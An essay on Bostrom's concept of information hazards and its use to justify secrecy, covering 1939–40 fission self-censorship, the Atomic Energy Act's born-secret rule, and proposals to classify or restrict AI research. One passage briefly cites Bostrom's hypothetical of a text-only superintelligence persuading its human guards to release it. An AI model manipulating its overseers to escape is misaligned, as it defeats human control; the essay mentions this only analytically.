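# Information hazards: Bostrom's concept and its use to justify secrecy in AI research

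## What Bostrom meant by an information hazard

An information hazard, or infohazard, is a risk that arises when true information spreads. The term covers the genome of a lethal virus and the design of a thermonuclear weapon, but also the result of a football match that somebody has recorded to watch later. It comes from *Information Hazards* (2011) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, who sorted such risks into more than thirty types. Researchers in biosecurity and artificial intelligence adopted the term. In AI, it became a reason not to publish. People who build or study AI systems have withheld results, methods and whole models, saying that others could use them to do harm.

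People kept dangerous knowledge secret long before the term "information hazard" existed. Armies guard their plans and firms guard their recipes for their own benefit, while a scientist who speaks of an information hazard usually means that secrecy protects everyone. Bostrom's definition covers all three cases, and its breadth causes much of the trouble in later arguments about secrecy.

### The definition and its limits

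Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". A 2009 draft of his paper, *Information Hazards*, gives the same definition.

Bostrom leaves out falsehoods, such as a patient's belief that a carcinogenic drug is safe, because many of the ways they cause harm are obvious. He also leaves out commands. A dictator's order to invade causes harm through its force as an order, and Bostrom wants to study the harm that comes from learning a fact.

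Whether a fact is a hazard can depend on whose side one takes. If the police learn where a criminal is hiding, they may harm him by arresting him, but Bostrom does not count this as a risk, because it is sometimes right to harm. From the criminal's point of view, the possibility that somebody will report his whereabouts is an information hazard. A company and its customers could likewise disagree about whether a fact is hazardous, and both could be using the word correctly.

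A hazard also need not be bad on balance. Bostrom imagines a mother on her deathbed whose only son has died in a distant war, and a letter with the news is on its way. If it arrives before she dies, she will spend her last days in agony instead of dying in peace. The letter's contents are therefore a hazard to her, but she is not necessarily better off without them. She may need to change her will, and a habit of hiding bad news may weaken trust. Some moral theories also hold that a person's life goes worse if she is ignorant of the things that matter most to her, however content she feels.

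A hazard is a risk, and the harm often never happens. Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards*, an explainer for readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later proves safe. The explainer suggests the weaker phrase "potential information hazard" when nobody can name a specific way harm could occur, and it advises against applying the label to all biological research.

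Writers on AI have not always used the term in Bostrom's sense. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) treats the leaking of private or sensitive facts by language models as an information hazard, but says that correctly inferring sensitive information is not necessarily a hazard, since transparency can also protect people. By Bostrom's definition, the hazard would remain, and the protection would be a benefit to weigh against it.

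### How the information travels

Bostrom first sorts hazards by what he calls modes of information transfer. A data hazard lies in specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a pathogen or the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard lies in a general idea, even without the details. The idea that a fission reaction could drive a bomb may be all the guidance a well-prepared team needs to work out the rest. Sometimes a demonstration alone is enough, because it shows others that the effort can succeed. Withholding a blueprint while announcing that the device works therefore removes only part of the hazard.

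An attention hazard arises when someone draws attention to a fact that is already public. Bostrom reasons that an adversary who wants to do damage must search through countless methods, most of them poor. From a public debate about defending against viruses, he can learn that viruses are a promising place to look. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two cases. When Western powers renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan took this as a sign that such weapons were useful and developed its own. Decades later, American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a programme. Some biologists now write with this in mind. One paragraph of *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* deliberately has no citations, on the ground that each link to a public hazard makes the dangerous details a little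 easier to find.

Trying to suppress an idea can have the same effect. An adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable and put more work into it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a memoir by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright. Bostrom thinks the book is rather dull, but it became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

The other modes have played a smaller part in arguments about scientific secrecy. A template hazard comes from an example that people imitate, perhaps without noticing, such as a bad role model or a firm's way of organising itself, which a competitor might copy. In a signaling hazard, the harm comes from what people learn about the speaker. Serious academics may avoid a subject that attracts cranks because working on it would make them look like cranks too, and the subject then lacks the able researchers it needs.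 An evocation hazard comes from how something is told. A vivid account of an event can stir up mental states that a dry account would not.

### The kinds of harm

Bostrom also sorts hazards by effect, so the same item can appear in both schemes. Only some of these types matter for secrecy in research.

An enemy hazard is the risk that an enemy or potential enemy grows stronger by learning something. A small example is a burglar who learns when a family will be out. The larger examples come from military research, where a country may invent a weapon, have the design stolen or leaked, and later face that weapon in war. Secrecy is the usual remedy, but Bostrom notes that a leading power may sometimes do better to slow its research. If secrecy can keep it only about one generation of weapons ahead of its rivals, inventing faster does not lengthen its lead and brings both sides sooner to more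 destructive wars.

A competitiveness hazard requires no ill will. Bostrom's example is a job applicant who loses to a rival who knew more. When the competitors are firms, he speaks of an intellectual property hazard, the risk that a rival obtains a firm's valuable knowledge and the firm's position weakens as a result. This ordinary business risk is an information hazard in the same sense as the risk from releasing a pathogen's genome. The defences he lists include patents, non-disclosure agreements and pay that discourages employees from leaving.

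Knowledge can also endanger the person who has it. Bostrom calls this a knowing-too-much hazard, and his main example is the death of Stalin's second wife, Nadezhda Alliluyeva, in 1932. She apparently killed herself after a quarrel with her husband, but the official cause of death was appendicitis. Two doctors declined to sign the false certificate, and a court later condemned them to death in a trial that allegedly concerned something else.

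In a spoiler hazard, the information itself harms the person who learns it. When Bostrom's father missed a football match because he was at work, he would avoid all news until he could watch the repeat, but Bostrom's grandfather, who had seen the match live, could not resist hinting at the result. Bostrom describes several types of hazard that harm the person who learns the information but doesn't name the group, which can be called "self-infohazards". Some later writers use "infohazard" only for this group. Convergence Analysis considers this a mistake because the most worrying hazards threaten other people.

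A norm hazard arises when information threatens a social norm, since many norms hold only because people expect others to follow them. An honest person does well in a country with little corruption but gets exploited in a very corrupt one. True information about how others behave can therefore push a society from the better state to the worse. Exceptions to a norm can have the same effect, and Bostrom describes the view, which he associates with social conservatives, that even a small adjustment to one norm may weaken the authority of the rest.

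Development hazards come from progress itself, regardless of who makes it or who their rivals are. Physicists who entered their field for the joy of discovery became complicit in perhaps 200,000 deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and some of the theory behind the bomb came from basic research with no military purpose. Bostrom applies the category broadly enough to include medical and agricultural advances that save infants, because he writes that they might lead to overpopulation.

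He also includes a type called "artificial intelligence hazard", a misleading name for readers familiar with the debate about publishing AI research. It refers to the danger that a program poses through its own cognitive powers. For example, a superintelligence that could communicate only by text might persuade its human guards to let it out. That danger comes from what the machine does, regardless of who has read about it. Risks from publishing AI research belong elsewhere in his scheme, with the risks from other dangerous technologies, and are mostly development hazards.

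The same information can pose different hazards to different groups. Suppose a company discovers a much better way to train AI systems. The method may be a development hazard to the public and an enemy hazard to the company's government, and it is an intellectual property hazard to the company's shareholders. If the company withholds the method and cites "information hazards", it has not yet said which of these it means.

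### What Bostrom thought should be done

Bostrom's paper gives very little basis for conclusions about policy. He warns at the start that he will not try to determine how common or serious the harms are or how they compare with the benefits of information, and that anyone who wants to draw policy conclusions would have to do this first. His closing discussion keeps to that limit.

Bostrom writes that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is no response. The benefits of information may so far exceed its harms that societies still invest too little in it, even after counting every hazard. Ignorance is also dangerous, often more so. When a response is necessary, it does not have to be secrecy. People can insure against a risk or put less effort into discovering certain things. A filmgoer who fears spoilers can stop reading reviews. Sometimes the danger comes from partial information,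 and supplying more removes it. A change of policy may also remove the harm without restricting the information. For example, if genetic tests threatened to wreck private health insurance because people who knew they were at high risk would buy more of it, a state could pay for everyone's care.

Bostrom is wary of restricting information. He notes that policies that do so have often served special interests, and he quotes at some length from *The Weapon of Openness* (1989), an essay about Cold War military technology by Arthur Kantrowitz, an engineering professor at Dartmouth College. The quoted passage describes a culture in which "access to deeper secrets conveys higher status". People who rise in such a culture draw much of their power from access to classified information, so it is no surprise that they regard publication as a threat to national security. Bostrom comments that secrecy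 breeds corruption and that outsiders often have reason to doubt insiders who insist on it.

The essay is more even-handed than the quotation. Just before the quoted passage, Kantrowitz concedes that research workers, himself included, start with a strong bias towards openness because academic science rewards people for publishing. He also accepts that some secrets, such as the positions of submarines, add to a country's strength. His case against secrecy in research rests on how people correct mistakes. Some errors embarrass nobody and are easy to fix. Others are what he calls cherished errors, on which powerful people have staked money or prestige. In open science, critics attack a cherished error at meetings and in journals. A secret project has few critics, and the dispute turns into a political fight. He thinks the damage from this takes time to appear, which is why the new scientific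 organisations of the Second World War could work well in secret for a while.

It is hard to tell how much of this is true. *Thoughts on the weapon of openness*, a sympathetic assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that Kantrowitz offers few concrete examples and fewer sources, and that private companies routinely develop products in secret without collapsing. A commenter adds that bodies such as the US National Security Agency have worked in secret for decades with no obvious decline, and argues that the burden of proof therefore lies with those who think the harm from secrecy grows over time. Both objections concern whether secrecy makes organisations worse at their work, not the narrower point that Bostrom took from the essay, which is about whose word to trust. Research described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business offers a little evidence on that point. It found that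 people associate access to an organisation's secrets with status and meaningful work, and also with isolation.

However, Bostrom then warns that future advances may produce knowledge that could, if misused, cause an existential catastrophe, and that information hazards are "ubiquitous, potentially serious, and often non-obvious". He ends with two opposed responses. One is to give up the unquestioning devotion to truth that universities profess and to ask which fields people should promote, which they should leave alone and which they should perhaps actively impede. Since scholars tend to favour their own field, outsiders would have to take part in the decision. The other is to point to what free inquiry has achieved and to the dangers of controlling it. Supporters of this response can accept that some truths do harm and still believe that people do better on balance by staying loyal to enlightenment.

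Bostrom does not choose a policy, saying that policy analysis is beyond the scope of the paper. He adds that perhaps the strongest reason for uncompromising openness is itself an information hazard, specifically a norm hazard, because the norm of truthful reporting may not survive if people allow themselves convenient exceptions. He returned to the question of openness in AI development in 2017.

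### From hazard to duty

Bostrom's paper mentions impeding a field of knowledge only as part of a response that he describes but does not adopt, though it is easy to read the paper as a justification for secrecy. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) cites it for the statement that in some areas the information hazards are so great that nobody should conduct the research. Its example is biological weapons research, some of which the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits. The statement may well be right, but the support for it comes from the treaty and from how terrible such weapons are.

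The fact that spreading information might harm someone does not by itself justify withholding it, because the same is true of almost any information. Bostrom sets no lower limit on how probable or how large the harm must be, and anybody may be the victim. If possible harm were reason enough for secrecy, nobody could study hard for a job interview or publish a way to save infants. Bostrom could not have published his paper either, because it names several dangerous pathogens whose genomes are in the public domain, which creates an attention hazard by his own definition. He says himself, in a parenthesis, that the risk in a development does not entail that it is bad on balance or that people ought not to pursue it vigorously.

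People can misuse other labels in the same way. "Dual use" is the usual term for research that people could apply for good or ill. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) objects that people use the term as a moral accusation, which silences researchers, or to justify broad restrictions without careful analysis.

Douglas (2014), in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour*, argues that a scientist whose work carries a grave enough risk of misuse bears a "deliberative burden", meaning that she must take the uses of her work into account, as an arms manufacturer must. She can meet this burden by assessing how people are likely to use the knowledge, or by finding a way to prevent misuse. The assessment may well lead her to publish.

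To get from a hazard to a duty of silence, then, one needs further premises, and they come down to the answers to five questions:

1. How likely is the harm, and how large?
2. Would silence prevent it?
3. What benefits would people lose?
4. Who decides, and what interest do they have in the answer?
5. What happens to norms of openness?

The size of the harm depends on who might use the information and on what they already have. Lewis and colleagues note that the same biological fact can be dangerous if a hostile state learns it but harmless if a lone terrorist without the equipment does. They also compare dangerous projects to puzzles. A piece matters less while many others are missing, and the hardest piece to find is the most hazardous to publish. People can rarely quantify these factors, so much depends on who bears the burden of proof. Lewis and colleagues treat uncertainty about a hazard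 as a reason for caution. In contrast, *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* observes that critics of life-science research have had to substantiate its risks while everyone assumed its benefits.

Keeping information secret may not help, even when the hazard is severe. A few highly capable misusers probably know the fact already or will soon find it, but if the likely misusers are many and unskilled, even an easily discovered fact may be worth keeping from them. Douglas is not much persuaded when scientists say, as they often do, that somebody else will publish anyway, because a delay of some months may give others time to prepare defences or regulations.

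Withholding information can prevent benefits that are easy to overlook because nobody sees them. In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently did not neutralise. They published their findings without the genetic sequence so that nobody could use it to make the toxin. According to Lewis and colleagues, this decision also kept most other groups from working on a treatment. The secrecy also delayed research that could show how dangerous the toxin was. When other laboratories did obtain samples, their results contradicted the original claims about both the sequence and the antitoxins.

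Secrecy also raises the question of who decides what to withhold. *Security Classification of Information* describes how officials usually assure citizens that they would agree with keeping a secret if they knew what the officials know, which citizens cannot check. The same can happen with research. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) warns that talk of responsible release may give people with a stake in an AI model a loophole for suppressing unwelcome findings about it. *Addressing the risks of dual use research* holds that scientists' biases and limited knowledge lead them to weigh risks and benefits badly, and proposes that they share the task with people better placed to do it. Douglas likes that idea in principle but points out that few bodies exist to share the task, and that scientists cannot leave it to regulators who are not doing it.

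Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, fears that without a procedure, the infohazard exception to norms of openness will become "a cover for selective opacity". He would require a committee with at least one outside member to sign a statement for each restriction. The statement would set out who might misuse the material and how, how plausible and serious the harm is, whether redaction or controlled access would be enough, what level of disclosure applies, and when the committee will review the decision. A public log would record that the restriction exists. This procedure answers much of the worry about who decides, but as Bostrom's *Spycatcher* example illustrates, people could also use the log to work out where to look for secrets. The required statement omits the benefits lost by restricting the material.

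Answers to the five questions do not automatically produce a verdict, and two people who agree on every fact could still reach different ones. The EA Forum's *Information hazard* entry rightly says that how to treat such hazards depends partly on moral views, such as whether knowledge is good in itself, and partly on what suppression would achieve.

### A trade secret

A small example shows the questions at work. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is not generally known and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Suppose that a paint manufacturer has found a way to dry pigment at half the usual cost. If a rival learns the method, the manufacturer's profits will fall. The method is therefore an intellectual property hazard and, by the definition, an information hazard. (Navaie avoids this result by keeping "information hazard" for material that could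 help people misuse a technology and treating commercial confidentiality as a different concern. Bostrom's scheme has no such division.)

The harm is fairly likely, but it falls on one firm, and its rival and the people who buy paint will gain much of what it loses. Secrecy would work until the rival took the product apart or hired away an employee. Meanwhile, most buyers would pay more than they need to. But firms that cannot profit from their discoveries have less reason to pay for research. Bostrom counts this as a risk to whole sectors of the economy, though he adds in a footnote that stronger protection is not always better. The firm that decides on secrecy also profits from it. Its secrecy hardly weakens norms of openness, since nobody expects a paint company to publish its methods.

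The hazard that a disclosure poses to a firm does not by itself create a duty to keep the firm's method secret. An employee who signed a non-disclosure agreement has that duty because she promised. A university chemist who works out the method by himself owes the firm nothing and may publish it, even though the hazard to the firm is the same. His position is much like that of a shopkeeper who cuts his prices to drive out a new competitor, which harms the competitor but, on a common view of how markets work, is not wrong.

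Now suppose that the drying process gives off a vapour that damages workers' lungs. Publishing the method would harm the firm as much as before, but keeping it secret would now prevent the workers from protecting themselves. The firm's stake in the decision would be a strong reason for someone else to make it. By Bostrom's definition, a spokesman could still truthfully say that the firm was withholding its method because of an information hazard.

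## Nuclear fission: from the physicists' silence to secrecy by law

In 1939, physicists led by Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee living in New York without a job, tried to keep the nuclear chain reaction secret because Nazi Germany might build a bomb. Unlike a company that hides its method to keep the profit, they stood to lose by their silence, because a scientist earns credit, and often money for further work, by publishing first.

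Szilard had worried about this for years. In 1933 he began to think that if a particle such as a neutron struck a nucleus and made it emit two more, each of those could strike another nucleus, and the reaction would grow very fast. He patented the idea, persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret, and in 1935 proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 history based on the participants' papers and on interviews, leading British physicists found secrecy alien to science and suspected that Szilard wanted to make money from the patent. They also thought, correctly, that his mechanism would not work.

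The historian Alex Wellerstein told Grace in 2014, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, that physicists of the time saw Szilard as something of a crank, perhaps accurately, since his patent depended on a nuclear process that nobody had observed. Szilard's warning therefore gave other scientists little reason to stop publishing.

### Szilard's campaign in 1939

In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Germany found the missing process when they discovered that neutrons split uranium atoms. According to Ord's *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), Hahn was uneasy about the Nazi regime but published almost immediately. Physicists now needed to know whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases neutrons, and how many. A chain reaction requires that, on average, more than one of these neutrons split another nucleus.

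Szilard wanted physicists to keep it secret if a chain reaction proved possible. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, responded with "Nuts!" As Szilard later told the story, Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction at 10 per cent, and their colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10 per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Szilard and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming a chain reaction would happen and taking precautions.

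On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote a tentative letter to Frédéric Joliot, who led a strong group in Paris. Szilard mentioned bombs that would be dangerous "particularly in the hands of certain governments", reported that physicists in New York were discussing whether to hold back publication, and promised to cable if they decided anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, saying that Columbia was working on fission but not mentioning secrecy. After weeks without a cable, the French concluded that the Americans had probably dropped the idea, and on 18 March *Nature* published their report that fission releases neutrons.

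Physicists at Columbia had found the same thing, and they posted their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to keep the work secret. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority and asked the journal to wait. When they heard about the French paper, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. He argued that if the Columbia group stayed silent, Joliot would have to agree to secrecy too, because the Americans would see his results without sharing theirs.

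The head of the Columbia group, George Pegram, took some time to decide between them, and Szilard's friends used that time to organise. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf cabled a friend in Joliot's group, proposing a plan. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, to prove who had been first, but the journals would not print them until it was certain that no harm would follow. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts in the meantime. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr doubted that a bomb was feasible or that secrecy would work, but he went along. A group in Washington agreed too, and the organisers brought in the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important physics paper in the United States.

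Joliot refused. His group first replied that the proposal was reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported neutrons from uranium. Szilard answered that the report concerned a different and harmless kind of neutron. Joliot then cabled that his opinion was to publish now. Weart lists his reasons. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact that, as far as he knew, came from two refugees loosely connected to Columbia. He might lose funding for work on nuclear power if rivals published first. He also thought manuscripts would probably reach Germany anyway. Finally, his group believed a bomb was many years away. This was true of the only kind of bomb anyone had then imagined, which needed tons of natural uranium.

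The French also believed that laboratories everywhere were racing to measure these neutrons, when only Columbia was, and Columbia was offering to wait. But Joliot had no good way to know that Szilard spoke for Columbia, and Fermi's letter suggested otherwise. Later in April, Joliot wrote to Szilard that he accepted the principle of an agreement, but that it could work only if it covered every laboratory likely to take up the question.

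That condition seems fair. The harm Szilard feared was enormous, but Joliot had promised nothing, and his silence would have helped only if others kept quiet too. However, he had an interest in publishing, and the organisers had persuaded more laboratories than he realised.

On 22 April *Nature* published the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments, and by the end of the month German officials had held a secret meeting on fission. Pegram had already decided that secrecy was hopeless, and Columbia released its papers.

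### Voluntary censorship in 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission. American journals continued to publish fission research. The US government's uranium committee, led by Lyman Briggs, took no action on secrecy, and at a meeting in April 1940 an admiral suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

Szilard had already started withholding research. In February he sent the *Physical Review* a long paper on how to build a reactor and asked the editor not to print it. By his own account, he also let it be known in Washington that he would publish the paper unless the government took the subject seriously. He persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Szilard knew that withholding work did the most harm to researchers who had not yet made a name, and he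 had suggested to Briggs that a special fund might compensate them.

In May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element that could itself undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. He agreed to delay publication. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists, Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who had observed the first step of the process Turner had predicted. They had not seen any connection with fission, so they had no reason to withhold the result as dangerous.

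Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who had just joined a committee of the National Research Council. Breit wrote to journal editors asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee would release the harmless ones and show the sensitive ones to a few colleagues. It would publish these too once the danger had passed, with their original dates and a note on the writers' public spirit. Within weeks the committee controlled everything American physicists published on fission, and no official took part. When a team in California discovered plutonium at the end of 1940, it submitted two letters to the *Physical Review*, but the details did not appear until after the war, as a book review in Inference (2021) recounts.

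Breit succeeded where Szilard had failed partly because he had an institution behind him and needed only one country's journals to agree. He also protected the authors' claims to priority. But the war probably mattered most. German troops were pursuing the defeated French army when the editors received his letters, and Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

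### What the silence achieved

The withheld result that historians discuss most concerns graphite. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down so that they split more uranium. Graphite, a form of carbon, is an obvious candidate, but it works only if it absorbs hardly any neutrons. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Anderson measured the absorption and found it extremely small. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret, but he agreed after Pegram asked him too.

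Later that year German scientists made their own measurement and got it wrong. They gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

Others are more sceptical. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation that later adopted a policy of keeping its own research private by default, commissioned a study of Szilard from the researcher Katja Grace. According to the summary in MIRI's *New report* (2015), his efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but this may not have made much difference, because the Germans were far behind for unrelated reasons. Ord points out that a graphite reactor opened only one of two routes to a bomb, and that both needed vast political support. At its peak the American programme employed about a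 thousandth of the US population. The evidence also suggests that the Germans never considered using fast neutrons, without which a uranium bomb would fizzle. The correct figure might well have given Germany a working reactor, but a bomb before 1945 still looks unlikely.

The silence worked by leaving an enemy's mistake uncorrected. Kantrowitz complained that secret science does the same to one's own side, and to some extent it did so here. Weart notes that the British also regarded carbon as a poor choice, and that Fermi's figure could have led them to a different approach. The success also depended on luck, because nobody at Columbia knew that the Germans would measure badly. If the Germans had measured well, the secret would have gained a few months at most.

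Silence can also reveal information, and so create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist who had discovered that uranium sometimes splits spontaneously, searched the foreign journals in 1942 for articles on fission. According to the Linda Hall Library, he found that nobody in England, the United States or Germany had published any for two years. He concluded that these countries were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union build one too.

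It is unclear whether Flyorov's letter by itself made a difference, according to a New York Review of Books discussion of David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb. Maslov (1941), in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to People’s Commissar of Defence of USSR*, had already proposed military work on atomic energy, relying largely on research published abroad. The army recalled Flyorov from the front in 1943, after Soviet intelligence had confirmed the Western project, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. The gap in the journals was thus one of several clues, and spies probably supplied better ones.

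Wellerstein thinks the campaign's main effect was on institutions. It got physicists thinking about security and created their first serious system for reviewing publications, which civilian officials and then the army took over. Wellerstein told Grace that the people who built the system expected it to be temporary. It soon inconvenienced them. Szilard recalled that in the spring of 1940 Briggs at first meant to leave him and Fermi out of a meeting about their own work because the matter was secret. Szilard and Teller later argued for open publication.

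### Secrecy by law

Vannevar Bush, who had directed American science during the war, doubted that secrecy could last and recommended international control. In September 1945 he wrote to President Truman that the secret of the bomb lay mainly in the details of its construction and in the manufacturing processes. He added that the country could not keep scientific knowledge from Russia without also keeping it from most American scientists. In Bostrom's terms, Bush thought the ideas would spread even if the data stayed secret for a while.

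Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in 1946 and revised it in 1954. The Act created a category called "restricted data", which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and on the use of that material to produce energy. The only exceptions are data that the government has removed from the category. Mark and Scher (2025) describe the category in *Governing AI R&D*, a legal study of how far the US government could restrict AI.

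Anything that fits the definition of restricted data is secret from the moment somebody creates it, whereas most official secrets begin when an official decides to classify a document. Lawyers therefore call restricted data "born secret". The rule applies even to a university physicist who has never worked for the government. Breit had to ask authors and editors to cooperate, but the Act forbids anyone to disclose restricted data until the government permits it.

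The 1954 revision loosened the system somewhat. It gave industry access to information for nuclear power and directed officials to encourage the free exchange of ideas. The Act makes it a crime to pass on restricted data with intent to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation, but prosecutors seldom use this provision. A public trial could expose more secrets, and prosecutors often charge leakers under the Espionage Act instead.

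Mark and Scher suggest that the Act may have had some indirect success, since only nine states have nuclear weapons and there are no widely publicised reports of any other group obtaining one. But uranium enrichment is also very hard, so these facts don't show how much was due to secrecy and how much to scarce material. The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, a discussion of Wellerstein's book *Restricted Data*, argues that secrecy has done little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and has stifled public debate about them. Physics World's review of the book describes how, from the 1970s, the government's efforts to hide bomb designs drew more attention to them.

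### United States v. The Progressive

In 1979 *The Progressive*, an American magazine, planned to print an article called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop it.

A government order that forbids publication in advance is a prior restraint, and American courts presume that such orders violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Eight years earlier the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read that case as allowing a prior restraint only if publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people, so a general appeal to national security is not enough.

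The Wisconsin court decided that a recipe for a hydrogen bomb met this test and forbade publication. It reasoned that the right to free speech could not cover information destructive enough to end both that right and the right to life. Mark and Scher know of no other case in which a court has directly addressed the born-secret rule.

The order did not keep the secret. While the case was still open, another newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter that revealed the main points. The government dropped the case, and no higher court ever ruled on it. The rule therefore still stands, but only one trial judge's decision supports it, and that decision does not bind courts elsewhere. The case also shows the limits of a legal order against people who do not fear it, since the letter's writer, like Joliot, needed only to mail the information.

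### Proposals to treat AI research alike

Mark and Scher examine how a law classifying AI research could survive in court, though they do not specifically endorse making such a law a priority. Under such a law, Congress would give certain agencies the power to classify kinds of research that might help malicious users or lead to uncontrollable AI systems. Publishing that research would carry consequences similar to those for publishing other classified information. No agency has this power now, and recent Supreme Court decisions mean that only an explicit act of Congress could grant it.

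The First Amendment would probably protect much of what the law tried to restrict. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat research papers and training algorithms as speech, because people write them for other people to read. They don't expect courts to treat a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained system, the same way, because weights instruct a machine. The government would therefore find it legally easier to stop a company from releasing a model than to stop a professor from explaining how to build one. Courts could uphold a licensing scheme for models if it had clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge, and if the government had to justify each refusal. A ban on papers would have to meet the test in the Pentagon Papers case.

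*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers international restrictions on AI research. It starts from a draft agreement that Scher and several colleagues wrote in 2025 to prevent the premature creation of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agreement would bar signatories from doing the most dangerous research even in secret, whereas the Atomic Energy Act lets the government continue the research it hides.

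The draft divides "restricted research" into controlled research, which inspectors would monitor, and banned research, which nobody would be allowed to do. The ban would mainly cover work likely to make the most advanced AI systems more capable. It might also cover the design of better AI chips and work that would make cheating easier, such as methods for training a model on computers in many places. Scher does not say exactly where the boundaries should lie. Each country would have to prohibit and prevent banned research, perhaps with prison sentences. As Scher describes it, the draft bans the research itself, so publishing a banned result would reveal that someone had committed a crime.

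Pre-publication review would apply to organisations and researchers whose lawful work comes close to the banned kind. Before publishing a result, they would send it to the verification authorities, which might include staff from several countries. Reviewers would check whether it contained banned research, perhaps using automated classifiers to save time. As a further step, researchers would register their plans before starting. Scher thinks this would mostly prevent accidents and also make it harder for a violator to plead ignorance. The arrangement resembles Breit's committee, but Breit's was voluntary and promised authors eventual publication.

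McMillan and Abelson's letter shows how such a review could fail. Neither they nor their journal recognized how their result could be used, and Scher concedes that it is inherently difficult to predict what research will lead to. A cautious reviewer would have to block a great deal of harmless work to catch the one dangerous paper.

### Objections and replies

The main legal objection is that the harm is speculative. In 1979 the government could point to bombs that had already destroyed two cities. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint for a speculative risk, even a risk to human survival. They reply that in 2010 the Supreme Court let the government forbid people to train terrorist groups in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that the groups were about to attack the United States.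 But that ruling supports licensing models more than banning papers, since, as they admit, the government had less to prove in that case. A law that classified AI research in general would probably fail, but a narrow one covering, say, instructions for making a biological weapon with an AI system would have a better chance.

In a 2005 article cited by Mark and Scher, Howard Morland also made a democratic objection to the born-secret rule. He complained that it exempts from the First Amendment the only public policy that has ever put the nation's survival at risk. If AI is as dangerous as supporters of classification believe, the public has a strong interest in knowing how it works. Mark and Scher also want Congress to exempt an AI agency from many of the usual steps for making rules, which include a period in which outsiders may object. Their reason is that these steps can take most of a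 year, and AI changes faster than that.

Scher acknowledges that governments could misuse some of his proposed mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He suggests that automated reviewers could report violations and reveal nothing else. This would protect a company's trade secrets, but it would not help a scientist who disagrees with the reviewers about what counts as a violation. He leaves the design of safeguards to future work.

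The practical objection is that inspectors could not find the research. Scher cites a study by his colleague Peter Barnett of the methods behind two large language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of the innovations had needed less computing power than eight H100s, a common AI chip, can supply. That is more than most people own, but Scher knows of no way to find every such cluster. The results can also be very easy to pass on, because many useful secrets about AI algorithms are small pieces of knowledge and leakers no longer need a willing newspaper. In 2023, secret American military documents spread through chat rooms on Discord, a messaging service popular with gamers.

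Scher replies that many ideas that work in a small experiment fail in a large one, so researchers who want to advance frontier AI need big data centres, which are easier to find. Inspectors could examine the training code there for methods that nobody had published before the ban, and governments could offer rewards and asylum to whistleblowers. He also argues that the law would deter people. He guesses that effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. These replies are much more convincing for companies and universities than for a state with a secret data centre, which Scher considers the most difficult challenge.

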